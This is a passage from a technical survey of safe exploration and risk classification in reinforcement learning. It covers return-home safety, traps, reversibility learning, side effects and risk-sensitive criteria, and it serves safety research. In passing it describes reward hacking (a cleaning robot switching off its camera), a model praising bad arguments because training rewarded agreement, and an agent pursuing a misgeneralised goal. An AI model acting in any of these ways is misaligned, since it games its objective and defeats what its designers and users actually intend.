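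The second experiment covered less of the safe area. Its backup policy was worse at avoiding low rewards, so the safety function rejected actions that a better backup would have made safe. Such rejections only lose information, but wrongly accepting an action could wreck a turbine, and the method does not estimate how wrong its safety function might be. Hans and colleagues leave this as an open question, along with how to handle random environments and environments with many variables, since BurnSim is deterministic and has only two variables. Later methods partly address these questions by exploring with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty.

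### Keeping a way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) make the same criticism of Hans and colleagues, who rely on the best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignore how uncertain it is. Their own definition of safety starts from ergodicity and needs neither a list of bad states nor a reward threshold. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. The guarantees of Rmax and similar exploration strategies depend on ergodicity, which most physical systems lack; a helicopter, for example, cannot fly home after a crash.

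Moldovan and Abbeel require less than full ergodicity. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, there is a return policy that brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

Simpler definitions fail. For example, it is not enough to forbid dangerous states, because whether a state is safe depends on the policy. Suppose a robot falls through a hatch on 10% of its passes through a corridor. If it goes through once, it has a 90% chance of getting home, but if it has to go through 20 times, the chance drops to 12%.

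The existence of a way back is also not enough, because the robot may not know which way it is. Suppose the robot drops into a room with two unmarked exits, one leading home and the other to a fall down the stairs. Whichever exit leads home, some policy takes it, but the robot has only a 50% chance of picking that policy.

Planning with the average of the possible environments fails here as it did in the bridge example. If the door home is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked, then in the average model each attempt to open it has a 50% chance of success. A robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually according to that model, but its actual chance of being locked in permanently is 50%.

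Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard logic puzzle, into a building with rows of three doors. Each door opens only if a certain statement is true, and some doors depend on opposite statements. The robot has a chance of getting through only if a single assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements opens at least one door in every row. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3SAT problem.

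They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty for every action whose effect it is unsure of. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent gives "always" a probability of p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). Suppose the robot could climb back up a ledge from four of the five floor heights it considers possible. Then p is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.32. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, so the lower bound v on its chance of getting home satisfies

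v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the bound doubles the probability of failure from 20% to 40%. In Moldovan and Abbeel's own grid world with these odds, the agent made the move when δ was 0.6 or less. The agent computes the best return policy first and then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, since each step brings new information.

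For a larger test, they simulated a rover on a real height map of a part of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, which makes a crater a potential trap. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps (the fall in entropy):

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
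| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped exploration, but the least cautious of the rovers that had a requirement learned by far the most. It accepted a risk of up to 30% of never getting back. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average model, without the penalties, did as badly as one with no requirement. Planning at 0.98 took about 6 seconds per step instead of 1.6. These figures all come from one site.

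### Traps and environments that forgive

An agent that only has to do well from now on does not need to be able to return to a particular state. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for environments in which an agent that starts without knowing the environment can eventually do as well as one that knew it from the start. They measure success by average reward over an unlimited future. They also drop the Markov assumption, so the effect of an action may depend on the whole history.

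Traps can prevent an agent from recovering from its mistakes. An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still achieve an average reward as high as the best policy would have achieved from the start. The agent does not have to return to an earlier state.

Recovery can still be too slow for learning. Suppose reward is available only at the bottom of an endless ramp, and the agent climbs or descends one metre per step. If it climbs for k steps by mistake, it needs k steps to get back, so the reward it loses on the way back is proportional to k. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment value-stable if the loss after k bad steps becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. The ramp would be value-stable if the agent could slide down from any height in one step.

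They prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, the guarantee is weaker, and the average repeatedly comes close to the best but may drop in between. A variant of one of their examples shows why the speed of recovery matters. Button A always gives a reward of 1. Button B may never give a reward, or it may give 2 after an unbroken run of presses longer than the total number of times the agent has pressed A, provided that total is large enough. To find out, the agent has to make ever longer runs on B, and each failed run lowers its average reward to a half or less. If it stops testing B, it may permanently miss the higher reward.

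Every ergodic MDP with finitely many states is value-stable, so this result covers the environments Rmax was designed for and others as well. Ryabko and Hutter also show that, under similar conditions, a policy in an environment with traps can guarantee the average reward still available from the worst trap. If the worst trap for a household robot is falling down the stairs and breaking, this is only the average reward it can get once broken. That guarantee is too weak to be useful to the robot's owner, so later theorems about traps assume that the agent can ask someone for help.

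### Cases that pull the definitions apart

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández put error states under risk-sensitive criteria, ergodicity under constrained criteria and fatal transitions under advice from a teacher. Because the survey groups the definitions by method, it is hard to see that they can conflict when applied to the same event. Three events that might happen to the robot vacuum cleaner illustrate this.

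- It pushes through a flap into a storeroom with its own dock and just as much dust. The flap does not open from the inside.
- It runs into a toddler's foot. The bruise heals within a week, and the robot carries on cleaning.
- It drops into the room with two unmarked exits, one of which leads over the stairs.

| | Hans and colleagues' definitions | Return home with probability 0.9 | Recoverability |
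|---|---|---|---|
| One-way flap | Safe | Unsafe | Recoverable |
| Bruised foot | Fatal only if the reward is low enough | Safe | Recoverable |
| Two exits | Critical | Unsafe | Not recoverable |

The return condition forbids the agent from going through the flap, although doing so does no harm. A designer could count the storeroom as a second home, but would have to know in advance which places are as good as the original home.

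The return condition is too weak to rule out the bruise, because the robot can still drive home afterwards, and one bad reward does not change an average over infinitely many steps. Both the return condition and recoverability protect the agent's own future, which a finite harm to somebody else does not affect. Hans and colleagues' definitions cover the bruise only if somebody has given it a reward below the threshold, and error states cover it only if somebody has put it on the list. As with the scratched wall, people have to supply that information. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows several constraints at once, so a designer can combine a return condition with a limit on the probability of leaving a set of approved states and actions.

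The room with two exits is critical rather than supercritical, because a policy that takes the correct exit exists. The definition doesn't depend on whether the robot knows that policy. In practice the robot needs to know the way out, and Hans and colleagues rely on the backup policy for this. The return condition accounts for the robot's uncertainty, so the robot's chance of returning is 50%. Labeling the exits raises that chance to 100%, but the room is still critical. The house is not recoverable with or without labels, because the robot can still fall down the stairs.

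### Learning what can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent needs a probability for each possible environment, which a robot with only raw experience does not have. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from the order of events. A network takes two states and predicts which came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. If two states occur in either order equally often, the change between them is probably reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains a classifier to judge whether a single state is reversible, and uses it to check whether the agent is already in an irreversible state and needs somebody to intervene.

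In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that a network trained on the order of events, like that of Grinsztajn and colleagues, learns from the agent's habits. If a robot always cleans the kitchen before the hall and never goes back, the network may classify the doorway between them as one-way. Their method instead records how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of taking an action there, and reduces the reward for actions after which it seldom returns. It also rolls the agent back to its previous state if a step turns out much worse than expected.

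Sorstkins and colleagues tested their method mainly on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 squares with a cliff along one edge. Over 100,000 episodes, an ordinary learning agent fell 2.2 times per episode, and an agent using the full method fell 0.004 times. But rollback alone also reduced falls to 0.004 per episode, while the reversibility penalty alone raised them to 2.4. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The learned estimate of reversibility did not contribute to the improvement in either task.

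Rollback also doesn't give the agent foresight, because the program sees the outcome of a step before undoing it. In the taxi task, the ordinary agent made about 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode. The agent with rollback alone made almost none but needed about 110 rollbacks, so it seems to have tried just as many illegal actions as the ordinary agent. In Cliff Walking, the full method's average return (−179.8) is almost exactly the total penalty for its steps if undone steps, including undone falls, are not penalised. A real robot that stepped off a landing would already have fallen down the stairs before the program could undo the step. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback needs a way to restore the previous state, which is simple in a simulated grid and can be difficult in a real system.

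A fall in Cliff Walking is also reversible. The agent loses 100 points and goes back to the start, so the fall is perfectly safe by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, which depends on whether the agent can return to where it started.

The method's performance also depends on what the agent assumes before it has any data. It worked best in Cliff Walking when the agent initially assumed that almost every action was irreversible, and in the taxi task when it assumed that almost every action was reversible. Sorstkins and colleagues found these settings by trying several in each environment, but doing this with a real robot on a staircase would mean letting it fall.

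## Classifying risks by cause, victim, severity and timing

In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that records what would cause a harm, who would suffer it, how bad it would be and how soon it would show. Labels such as "error state" or "trap", which identify where an agent must not go, leave out these details. They used the scheme to describe the risks in 72 papers. They searched six digital libraries for work on safe or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022. Of the 418 papers they found, they kept those that dealt with some notion of risk, proposed or extended a method, and tested it in an experiment.

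### Domain, policy and exploration risk

The scheme starts from a set of related transitions, such as "all the skids that end in a fall". Each transition's utility is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Designers choose how to value states. The examples below give every state a value of zero, so utility equals reward.

- A set of transitions is a domain risk if, for each of them, the same action in the same state could have had a better result outside the set.
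- A policy carries a policy risk if it can produce a transition that is worse than one a different action could have produced from the same state.
- A set of transitions is an exploration risk if K(s, a) < k and U(s, a, s′) < u for each of them. K is the agent's confidence in its knowledge of the action, which runs from 0 (no knowledge) towards 1, and U is the utility. The designers choose the thresholds k and u.

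Suppose moving forward beside the drop sends the robot over the edge 5% of the time. These falls are a domain risk, because each one gives a reward of −100 when the same move could have given −1. A deliberate step over the edge is a policy risk for any policy that includes it, but it is not a domain risk, because it always ends in a fall. With u = −50 and k = 0.9, it is also an exploration risk until the robot's confidence about that step reaches 0.9. Exploration risks are the only ones that disappear as the agent learns.

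Villalobos-Arias and colleagues leave policy risks out of the rest of their scheme because every non-trivial problem has them. Even the best policy usually has one, since an unlucky result of the best action can be worse than a lucky result of another action. They call a set of transitions a "risk factor" if it is a domain risk or an exploration risk.

This definition of exploration risk depends on the agent's assessment of its knowledge. If a robot is wrongly confident about a step it has never tried, that step does not count as an exploration risk, although it is more dangerous than one it is unsure about.

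Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also argue that, for an agent with no knowledge, every domain or policy risk is an exploration risk. To show this, they set the confidence threshold k just above the highest utility in the set. They must have meant the utility threshold u. If the highest utility is −1, k would be just above −1, and no confidence value is that low. With u in place of k the argument works, because every transition in the set then has a utility below u. But the same threshold would also make an ordinary move towards the dock an exploration risk, since that move earns −1 too, so the result is of little use for identifying danger.

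### Seven attributes and thirteen types

The 72 papers contain 178 risk factors. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues gave each of them one value for each of seven attributes.

| Attribute | Values, with the number of risk factors |
|---|---|
| Source: what mainly causes the risk | The agent 11; another agent or a person 16; the environment 151 |
| Target: who or what mainly suffers | The agent 148; another agent or a person 10; objects or surroundings 20 |
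| Severity: the worst possible harm | None 67; low 29; medium 45; high 15; fatal 22 |
| Uncertainty | Epistemic only 90; epistemic and aleatoric 88 |
| Interference with the agent's goal | Reversible 57; irreversible 74; blocking 47 |
| Frequency | Guaranteed 112; common 15; sporadic 3; uncommon 9; rare 4; very rare 0; unknown 35 |
| Timing of the loss | Immediate 127; delayed 51 |

A risk's source, target and severity depend on the real situation that the MDP models, so nobody can work them out from the MDP alone. Severity is medium for a bruise, high for a permanent injury and "none" for purely theoretical problems.

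Two of the other attributes have unusual definitions. Interference is irreversible if the agent can still reach its goal but ends with less reward, and blocking if it can no longer reach the goal. Frequency is the average probability of the bad result once the agent has taken an action that can cause it. If the action is stepping over the edge, its frequency is therefore classed as guaranteed, even if the robot never does it.

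Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also sorted the risk factors into 13 types. These are the five largest, along with one small type that matters for side effects:

| Type | Number | Meaning | Example on the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard state | 36 | An unsafe state from which the agent can carry on | A metal strip that scrapes the wheels |
| Death state | 32 | A state in which the agent has failed its task | The foot of the stairs |
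| Random transition | 22 | An action with an effect other than the intended one | A skid |
| Constraint | 20 | A rule with a penalty for breaking it | A speed limit |
| Cost | 16 | A price for an action, which the agent may choose to pay | A thick rug that drains the battery |
| Pollution | 6 | A lasting change that the agent makes to its surroundings | A scratched wall |

The remaining types include adversaries, variable rewards and random starting positions. Another, "danger sense", is information that warns the agent of a threat, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle. A random transition, such as a skid, is harmless unless there is something nearby to hit. The total of 178 is therefore a count of modelling features connected with risk, not all of which are dangers.

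### What researchers choose to study

Researchers in this sample mostly protected the agent. People or other agents are the main victims of only 10 risk factors. These come from seven papers, at least five of which involve investments or running a business. Seventeen papers contain a fatal risk, but only one of them is among those seven. Some fatal risks may involve only the loss of a machine, which the scheme also counts as fatal. But each risk can have only one main victim, so the table seems to list some crashes that could kill a passenger as harm to the car.

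The same bias affects the advice to designers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest eleven questions for finding the risks in a new problem. One is whether the agent can change its environment and, if so, whether the change could help or hinder the agent in reaching its goal. A designer answering this question could overlook damage that doesn't affect the goal, such as a broken vase.

Their definition of irreversible and blocking factors is too broad for the 121 factors to support their view that agents face dire consequences in real environments. If a robot loses one point for crossing a rug, the interference counts as "irreversible" because the final reward is lower. Blocking includes any event that restarts a training episode. Both terms differ from the earlier sense of "irreversible", in which a helicopter cannot fly home after a crash.

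The absence of very rare risks, those with a probability below 1% per risky action, is more worrying because such risks can still add up. If the robot made 20 moves beside the drop on each crossing and went over the edge on 0.5% of those moves, it would fall on about one crossing in ten. The 35 factors whose frequency Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could not determine may include some very rare ones. But rare events are hard to study in a short experiment because they take many trials to appear.

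Constraints were the most common approach, used in 18 of the 72 papers. None of the papers used a worst-case criterion. This may be partly because the search terms did not include "robust", a common label for worst-case methods. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that worst-case methods could be useful where human lives are at stake.

These counts cover experiments that researchers built, so they do not measure how dangerous learning agents are in use. Of the 168 experiments, 62 are robot control tasks and 42 are grid worlds, and 67 of the risk factors have no real-world severity. Holes in a grid may be common only because they are easy to program. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and AI agents, argues more generally that benchmarks and staged failures show what a system might do but not which breakdowns recur. Its remedy is to start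 from documented failures of deployed agents, although public incident records are uneven and often leave out what happened between the agent and the people involved.

### Ignorance as a cause

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues apply the source attribute inconsistently, though it should be one of the most useful when an agent doesn't know its environment. They list lack of knowledge among the causes that lie in the agent itself. They also say that every risk factor involves epistemic uncertainty, because the agent starts out knowing nothing about its MDP. If both are true, the agent is a cause of all 178 factors, but they attribute only 11 to it in their table.

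The discrepancy arises because the scheme allows each risk only one source, usually the hazard. If an agent falls into a hole it has never seen, the hole and the agent's ignorance are both causes, but the scheme lists only the hole. Even the scheme's example of a risk caused by the agent, a humanoid robot that loses its balance, comes from a paper that the table lists only under environmental causes.

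A better scheme would record the hazard separately from the reason the agent runs into it. On the landing, the hazard is always the drop, but the remedy depends on why the robot falls. If it falls because it has never tried the edge, somebody can warn it. If it skids at a rate it already knows, a warning won't help and it needs to stay further from the edge.

The uncertainty attribute has a related problem. Every factor is epistemic by definition, so the attribute records only whether chance is also involved. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude from the 90 purely epistemic factors that safer exploration could mitigate about half of the risks an agent faces, but this holds only where the agent can learn about a risk without having the accident first.

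### Side effects of incomplete knowledge

Saisubramanian and colleagues start from harm that appears after deployment, and they have set up a public collection of real incidents. They describe negative side effects by seven properties:

- Severity, from mild to safety-critical.
- Reversibility: whether the agent or somebody else can undo the effect.
- Avoidability: whether the agent can do its task without causing the effect.
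- Frequency, from common to rare.
- Stochasticity: whether the effect always follows under the right conditions or only sometimes.
- Observability: whether the agent can perceive the effect, or the conditions that trigger it, fully, partly or not at all.
- Exclusivity: whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task.

Two of their cases, the car that splashes pedestrians and the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair, appeared earlier. In a third, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing them around the house. The table classifies these cases under both schemes, assuming that the woman recovered fully and that the robot could resume cleaning once somebody had freed it from her hair.

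| | Scheme | Splashed pedestrian | Caught hair | Smeared mess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mapping | Agent or environment | Agent | Agent or pet |
| Target | Mapping | Person | Person | Floor |
| Timing | Mapping | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Interference with the goal | Mapping | Reversible | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Reversibility of the harm | Side effects | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible, by cleaning |
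| Avoidability | Side effects | Avoidable if there is a dry road | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Observability | Side effects | Unobserved | Partial | Unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Side effects | Task continues | Task stops until help comes | Task continues |
| Severity | Both | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Role of chance | Both | Small | Some | Small |
| Frequency per risky action | Mapping | Guaranteed | Common | Guaranteed |
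| Frequency in all use | Side effects | Common in wet weather | Rare overall | Rare |

The schemes classify the hair incident differently because they measure different losses. The side effect is reversible because the woman's injury heals, but the interference is irreversible because the robot loses cleaning time and therefore reward. If the robot instead breaks a vase and still reaches the dock with full reward, the interference is reversible, even though Saisubramanian and colleagues give a broken vase as their example of an irreversible side effect.

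They also differ on whether the splash is a risk. In the 2023 mapping, an exploration risk must have low utility, and a domain risk must have lower utility than another result. If the car's utility depends only on travel time, driving fast through the puddle is neither. The entries in the table hold only if the utility function includes the splash, but a designer who had thought to include it would already know about the problem.

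A risk's frequency also depends on whether it is measured per action or across all use. Catching hair may be common when the robot drives over a sleeper's head but still rare across all homes. It is less rare where people often sleep on the floor. A manufacturer can use the frequency per action to design a safer robot and the frequency across all use to decide where to sell it.

Only Saisubramanian and colleagues record whether the agent can observe the effect, and this is the most useful property for identifying a remedy. For example, a car with no variable for splashed pedestrians needs one added, while a robot that detects strands on the floor but mistakes them for dust needs examples that teach it the difference.

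Whether a side effect is avoidable determines whether the agent must make a trade-off. In earlier work, Saisubramanian and colleagues had the agent optimise its main task first and then reduce side effects within a permitted loss on that task, called the slack. If the wet road takes 10 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes, the car will take a dry road that takes 11 minutes but not one that takes 13. They advise against this method for safety-critical effects because it puts the task first.

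Rare events also receive little attention in research on avoiding side effects. Of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare, eight address only effects that follow with certainty, six address only frequent effects, and none specialises in rare ones.

### Wrong objectives and wrong beliefs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example.

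In the first group, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective, and harm would follow "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path if this saves time, which is a side effect. If a robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which is reward hacking.

In the second group, the designer can judge the robot's behaviour correctly, but it isn't practical to do so often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but it can't ask about every object.

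In the third group, the robot has the correct objective but incorrect beliefs. One such risk is unsafe exploration, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens. Another is distributional shift, in which the environment differs from the one the robot learned in. For example, a harsh cleaning product that worked on a factory floor could damage an office. Learning systems often remain confident in such situations, so neither the robot nor its owner gets a warning.

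Amodei and colleagues point out that more purposeful exploration can be more harmful than random moves. Suppose a robot is five moves from falling down the stairs. If it chooses each move at random from four directions, all five will lead towards the stairs about once in a thousand times. If it picks one direction at random and keeps to it for five moves, it falls one time in four. They also note that designers often prevent such accidents by programming in a rule, such as making a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all.

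*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned these problems into small test environments. Two standard learning agents became quite good at maximising the reward they could see, but failed the tasks in which that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. Better learning could not have helped, because the reward gave the agents no information about the missing part.

Amodei and colleagues classify side effects as a problem of wrong objectives. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a system with a legitimate objective can also cause them through ignorance, as the cars that stopped for seagulls did. Each description fits some cases. The boundary also depends on the agent's design. An agent with a fixed reward function that ignores broken vases has the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues also discuss making the agent uncertain about its reward function. If such an agent considers several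 reward functions possible, some of which penalise broken vases, it lacks knowledge that it could get by asking its owner.

### Mistakes as a separate class

Google DeepMind, an AI company, uses a similar division in its safety planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four risk areas:

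- misuse, in which a user sets out to cause harm;
- misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, in which the system causes such harm directly, within a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations or systems acting together.

Their example of a mistake is an AI system that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An AI system in a hospital could make a similar mistake if staff passed on an important fact by word of mouth instead of entering it in the records.

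In this broad sense, a system "knows" about a reason for harm if it could in principle predict that reason from what it learned in training, even if it cannot express it in words. Shah and colleagues call such reasons intrinsic. They include faulty training data and faulty reward functions. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings that the system has no information about. If a system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, that is a mistake. It is misalignment if the system praises a bad argument because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users.

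In principle, an overseer who had all the information the system had, and judged it correctly, could catch every case of misalignment but could still miss a mistake, because both would lack the relevant fact. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties that nobody expected.

They leave mistakes outside the scope of their plan because they are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and they argue that testing and other standard engineering practices have made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause it. They concede that this is partly because they set such a high threshold for severity. The most plausible exceptions, they think, are military uses and research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology. Their judgement therefore doesn't imply that smaller accidents, such as a robot falling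 on somebody, are rare or unimportant.

Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using shields to check actions, and deploying in stages. The first is hard to apply to an agent that learns by acting, because the agent becomes more capable through experience, and gaining that experience exposes it to danger.

### Exploration within and across episodes

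AI safety researchers debating what "safe exploration" means have distinguished two kinds of exploration. Across-episode exploration is how the training algorithm collects varied experience over many runs, and ε-greedy is a simple example. Within-episode exploration is how the policy itself gathers information it can use before the run ends, as when a robot presses one wheel on the boards to find out whether they are wet today.

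Bridge B from the earlier example shows why the difference matters for safety. A robot whose objective covers only a single trip has reason to inspect the bridge first. If it can't, it takes the detour (a loss of 5) instead of crossing (an expected loss of 10).

The calculation changes if the robot will make many trips and somebody replaces it after a collapse. Crossing once reveals whether the bridge is sound. Over three trips, taking the detour every time loses 15. Crossing on the first trip and then using what it has learned gives an expected loss of 10 on the first trip and 0.5 on each of the other two, for a total of 11. The robot therefore accepts a higher expected loss on the first trip to reduce its losses on later ones. This calculation assumes that the robot will be replaced and that 100 fairly represents the loss from a collapse.

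Some argue that research on safe exploration tries to reduce this sacrifice. Within-episode exploration arises from the pursuit of reward, while designers have to add across-episode exploration deliberately. Proponents of this view object to the usual description of the goal as avoiding accidental mistakes, because it's unclear whose accident is meant. An engineer would call any unintended failure an accident, but if the agent has goals of its own, an accident by its standards is only a failure to achieve them. Preventing such failures makes the agent more capable but not necessarily safer.

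Critics replied that the engineer's standpoint makes sense for current systems, because an engineer who wants to train a car without a single collision can guide its training with knowledge the car lacks. The critics asked for a case in which improving across-episode exploration would differ from preventing accidental mistakes, but got no example. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes the engineer's approach. Its method starts from policies trained in simulation or on recorded data, and the paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the agent keeps to its constraints with high probability throughout learning.

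Another reply was that the concept of an episode may not last. People learn without resets, and for an agent that does the same, the two kinds of exploration merge. Defenders of the distinction accepted this but thought one could still ask whether the training process rewards the agent for exploring. Another suggestion was to treat all of learning as one long decision problem and minimise regret, the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If a catastrophe accounts for most of the regret, an agent with low regret has to be safe. This depends on how regret is defined, because some measures compare policies only from the current state onwards and so don't count the loss from having entered a trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a regret guarantee for an agent that can consult a mentor in environments with irreversible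 changes.

The debate also identified a problem that exploration may never reveal: the agent may have learned the wrong objective. Suppose an agent was trained on small mazes in which a green arrow always marked the exit, and it learned to pursue green arrows. In a large maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will explore efficiently until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to test whether its designers wanted it to reach the arrow or the exit. An agent that was uncertain about its objective would have a reason to test this, but someone would have to give it a sensible range of objectives to consider.

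### Which classes depend on ignorance

To tell ignorance from a wrong objective, a designer can ask whether the harm would still occur if the agent knew its environment perfectly.

| Class | What the harm mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Exploration risk; unsafe exploration | Ignorance of what an action does |
| Distributional shift | Ignorance of how the new environment differs |
| Mistakes | Missing information or ability |
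| Domain risk | Chance, which remains under perfect knowledge |
| Side effects | A wrong objective in some cases, ignorance in others |
| Reward hacking; misalignment | A wrong objective, or a wrong goal learned in training |

Within-episode exploration can reduce the agent's ignorance of its environment, but it can also cause harm if the test is dangerous. Harm from across-episode exploration can come from ignorance or from a training rule that allows immediate losses in return for data. For example, the robot's random steps beside the drop cause falls even when its estimates are perfect.

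The splashed pedestrian is hard to classify by cause. If the car could predict the splash but had no penalty for it, the cause is a wrong objective. If it could not predict the splash, the cause is missing knowledge, and a penalty alone would not help because the car could not predict which actions would incur it. The car described earlier lacks both the variable needed to predict the splash and the penalty for it, so its designers have to supply both.

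Investigators can ask the two questions separately after a failure. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of AI agents from records of their actions, includes a checklist for judging whether the agent's goal matched the user's at a suspect step and whether all the required information was already available. If both answers are yes and the agent still departed from its instructions, the failure is classified as a failure to follow the plan. More data about the environment or a better objective would not necessarily prevent such a failure.

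## Safety criteria for an environment that behaves randomly

A robot that knows exactly how often its wheels skid still has to accept some risk of a fall, and the word "safe" does not settle how much. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five meanings of the word:

- the dictionary sense: protected from danger, risk or injury, or unlikely to cause them;
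- the control of recognised dangers until the risk is acceptable;
- never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, which they attribute to Hans and colleagues;
- acting, reasoning and generalising as people want;
- being able to reverse errors, which they attribute to Moldovan and Abbeel.

Requiring that an agent "never" fall rules out even a one-in-a-million chance, and calling a fall "unlikely" or its risk "acceptable" is vague without a number and a definition of what it measures. A safety criterion provides both in a formula. The simplest criteria take the environment's probabilities as given, so randomness is the only problem. An agent that is uncertain about those probabilities also needs an uncertainty set, the collection of environment models that could still be correct.

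Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can follow either of two policies that clean equally well. Under policy A, the robot drives over a metal strip that scrapes its wheels, for a cost of 1 in every episode. Under policy B, it avoids the strip but passes close to a lamp. It knocks the lamp over in 5% of episodes, for a cost of 20, and the other episodes have no cost. Both policies have an average cost of 1 per episode. In the formulas, C is the total cost of an episode and R is the return. Where a criterion uses only R, the example sets R = −C.

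### Criteria that change what the agent maximises

The ordinary objective is the expected return, E[R]. It depends only on averages, so A and B tie.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected values "can be treacherous" and proposed judging each policy by its worst possible outcome:

maximise over π: min R(w), taken over every course of events w that is possible under π

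Heger's example has two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ. For the second, both are 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the expected return picks the first policy and gains one point on average, but its worst return is 266 points lower. Under the worst-case criterion, the second policy is better than the first, and A is better than B.

To find such policies by experience, Heger changed the usual update for the value of an action:

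Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)]

The estimate can only fall, so good results cannot raise it again after a bad one. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested this method in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random moves, and found its extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. Gaskett also tried a softer version, which *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes as valuing each action as if, at every later step, the agent will with some probability take the worst action instead of the best. With that probability at one half, the agent was about as pessimistic but did sometimes reach the goal.

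The worst case depends on which events are possible, not on how likely they are, so a one-in-a-million fall counts as much as a guaranteed one. This also makes the criterion hard to learn. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent that has never seen a particular next state cannot easily tell whether that state is rare or impossible.

Exponential utility gives bad outcomes extra weight without letting the worst one decide everything:

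maximise −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)], with β > 0

For small β this is roughly E[R] − (β/2) Var(R), so a larger β means more caution. The survey by García and Fernández contradicts itself on the sign of β. In its general definition, a positive β means aversion to risk, but the formula that follows penalises variance only when β is negative. This is probably because some of the literature applies the formula to costs and some to rewards, which reverses the sign. In the version above, a positive β always means aversion to risk.

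With β = 0.01, policy B is as bad as a guaranteed cost of 1.10. This equivalent cost rises to 2.77 at β = 0.1 and 14.0 at β = 0.5, and it approaches the worst case of 20 as β grows further. For policy A, it is 1 for every β. A single parameter therefore covers the whole range from the average to the worst case, but few vacuum cleaner owners would know which value to choose.

The criterion can also become useless if β is too large. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that without discounting, the value is finite only if β is small enough. Suppose the robot gets tangled in a cable, receives a reward of −1 per step, and has a 10% chance of freeing itself at each step. Its expected total reward is −10. But once β exceeds about 0.105, the criterion weights the rare long entanglements so heavily that the value is minus infinity. Every policy with any chance of meeting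 the cable then gets this same value, so the criterion can't rank them. The exponential form was also hard to combine with learning. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, saw no obvious way to build an algorithm for it that works without a model of the environment. Researchers have since found some, including those in the 2025 paper.

Another criterion subtracts the variance directly:

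maximise E[R] − κ Var(R)

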